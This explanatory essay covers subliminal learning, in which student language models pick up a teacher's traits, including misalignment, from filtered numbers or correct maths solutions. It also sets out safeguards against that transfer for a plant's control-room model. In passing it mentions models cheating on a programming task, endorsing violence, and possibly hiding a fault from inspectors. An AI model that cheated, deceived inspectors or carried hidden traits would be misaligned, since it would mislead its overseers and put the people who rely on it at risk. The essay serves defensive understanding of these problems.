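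The researchers do not think this effect explains why leading models cheat today, and they found it only in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of that task. It is still a warning for anyone who trains on reasoning as well as results. If an operator's notes keep mentioning that he could bypass a safety lock, but he never does, a filter that checks only his actions would keep all his notes. Checking the reasoning too, as the mathematics researchers did, would catch the most obvious cases.

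### Traits that pass through harmless data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's trait through hidden traces in data that seem unrelated to it. They published an updated account in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a model (the teacher) to prefer owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a copy of the original model (the student) on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without this instruction had no such effect. They found similar effects for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

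They also used a teacher with a more dangerous trait, misalignment. Training on insecure code had made this teacher, GPT-4.1, sometimes endorse violence or other harm when answering ordinary questions. The teacher wrote number lists, and they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a separate experiment, the teacher solved school mathematics problems, and they kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment.

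| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student shows the trait | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Numbers | More than 60% | 12% |
| Misaligned | Numbers | About 10% | About a tenth as often |
| Misaligned | Correct mathematics solutions | About 8% | Less than 1% |

The last row is closest to the plant's problem because the researchers had filtered the data by outcome, keeping only examples with correct final answers. The students still learned something harmful that had nothing to do with mathematics.

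Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its tendency to choose owls depends on a alone. Engineers raise the teacher's a to 1, so its a + b also becomes 1. They then train the student to write the same numbers. The student's a + b must rise to 1, and standard training raises both parameters equally, to 0.5. So the student acquires half of the teacher's tendency to choose owls without seeing any mention of an animal.

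Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If teacher and student start with identical parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step of imitation on any data satisfies:

(change in student's parameters) · (change in teacher's parameters) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the changes parameter by parameter and adding the results, which in the example gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, except in rare cases where the product is exactly zero. The proof covers only small steps and does not show how strong the effect will be after full training.

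### How far hidden transfer reaches

The proof requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Cloud and colleagues found that animal preferences did not reliably pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share initial parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats, dogs or tigers chose these animals no more often than before. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports some transfer between different models, but much less than within one.

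The effect also depends on how engineers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters fixed. In its experiments, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when all of the model's parameters were trained.

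How often a student showed its teacher's preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, this rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without a system prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, but they worked with freely available models and could not examine GPT-4.1's training because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. Fragility is only partly reassuring, because a safety test with the wrong system prompt would have missed most of the wolf preference, which would then have returned in ordinary use. However, Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider traits such as favourite animals simplistic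 and call for research on more complex ones.

Human exemplars pose less of this risk. An operator's brain does not share a starting point with a language model, so the proof gives no reason to expect the student to pick up his unrelated traits from his key presses. The student can still learn any habit that appears in the log, such as taking greater risks near the end of a shift.

When the exemplars are models, a teacher closely related to the student may be easier to learn from, as Mistral's experience suggests, but their shared origin also makes hidden transfer more likely. The managers cannot tell from good test results whether a teacher is harmless, because a misaligned model may solve as many problems as a harmless one. Keeping only the teacher's correct answers does not reveal its other traits, and may still pass them on to the student.

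### Safeguards against hidden transfer

Removing suspicious content did not stop traits from passing to the student in Cloud's experiments. Rewording the data may not stop them either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing. Asking a model to read the data is also unlikely to help, because when Cloud and colleagues put the same examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change.

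The simplest safeguard that has worked in most tests is to use a teacher with a different starting point from the student's. The teacher need not be much weaker, but the developers must know where both models came from, because two models with different names may share an origin, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o seem to.

If the teacher and student must be related, engineers can reduce the transfer by changing the training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced much of the effect to divergence tokens, the few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written differently. When researchers excluded those tokens from training, most of the transfer disappeared. To find them, engineers need to compare teachers with different traits, which is harder when they do not know which trait to look for.

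Engineers can also add a penalty during training. The paper on mitigation tests one that discourages the student from moving far from its original behaviour, though such a penalty may also slow the learning engineers want. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* uses a more targeted penalty that limits how far the student's internal activity can shift in the direction associated with the trait. The penalty suppressed the transfer while preserving the student's performance on its task.

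*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that can identify and block a trait the engineers did not know about beforehand. This is closer to what the managers need, but the researchers tested it on only one small model with one size of LoRA add-on. It also relies on the trait appearing consistently across tasks, so it might miss a model that behaves well until a particular phrase or situation triggers something else, which is the kind of failure a plant's managers would most want to prevent.

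Engineers can also examine the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* shows how to identify acquired traits from the changes in a LoRA add-on, without access to the training data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits tend to transfer together, so signs of one unwanted trait are a reason to look for related ones.

The plant should also test the student's behaviour on matters other than alarms, using both the system prompt from training and the one it will have in the control room. For comparison, engineers could train a second student on equally accurate answers from an unrelated teacher. If only the first student suggests hiding a fault from inspectors, the managers should suspect its teacher, even if every alarm decision in the training data was correct.
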